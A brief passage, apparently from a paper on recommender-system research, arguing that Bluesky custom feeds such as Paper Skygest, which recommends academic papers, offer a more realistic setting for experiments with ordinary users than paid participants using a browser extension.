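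Custom feeds on Bluesky avoid some of these problems because people choose them for their own reasons and can drop them at any time. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers, and proposes using such feeds for experiments with ordinary users. These users are also self-selected, but their continued use of a feed is a more realistic test of it than paid participants keeping an extension installed.
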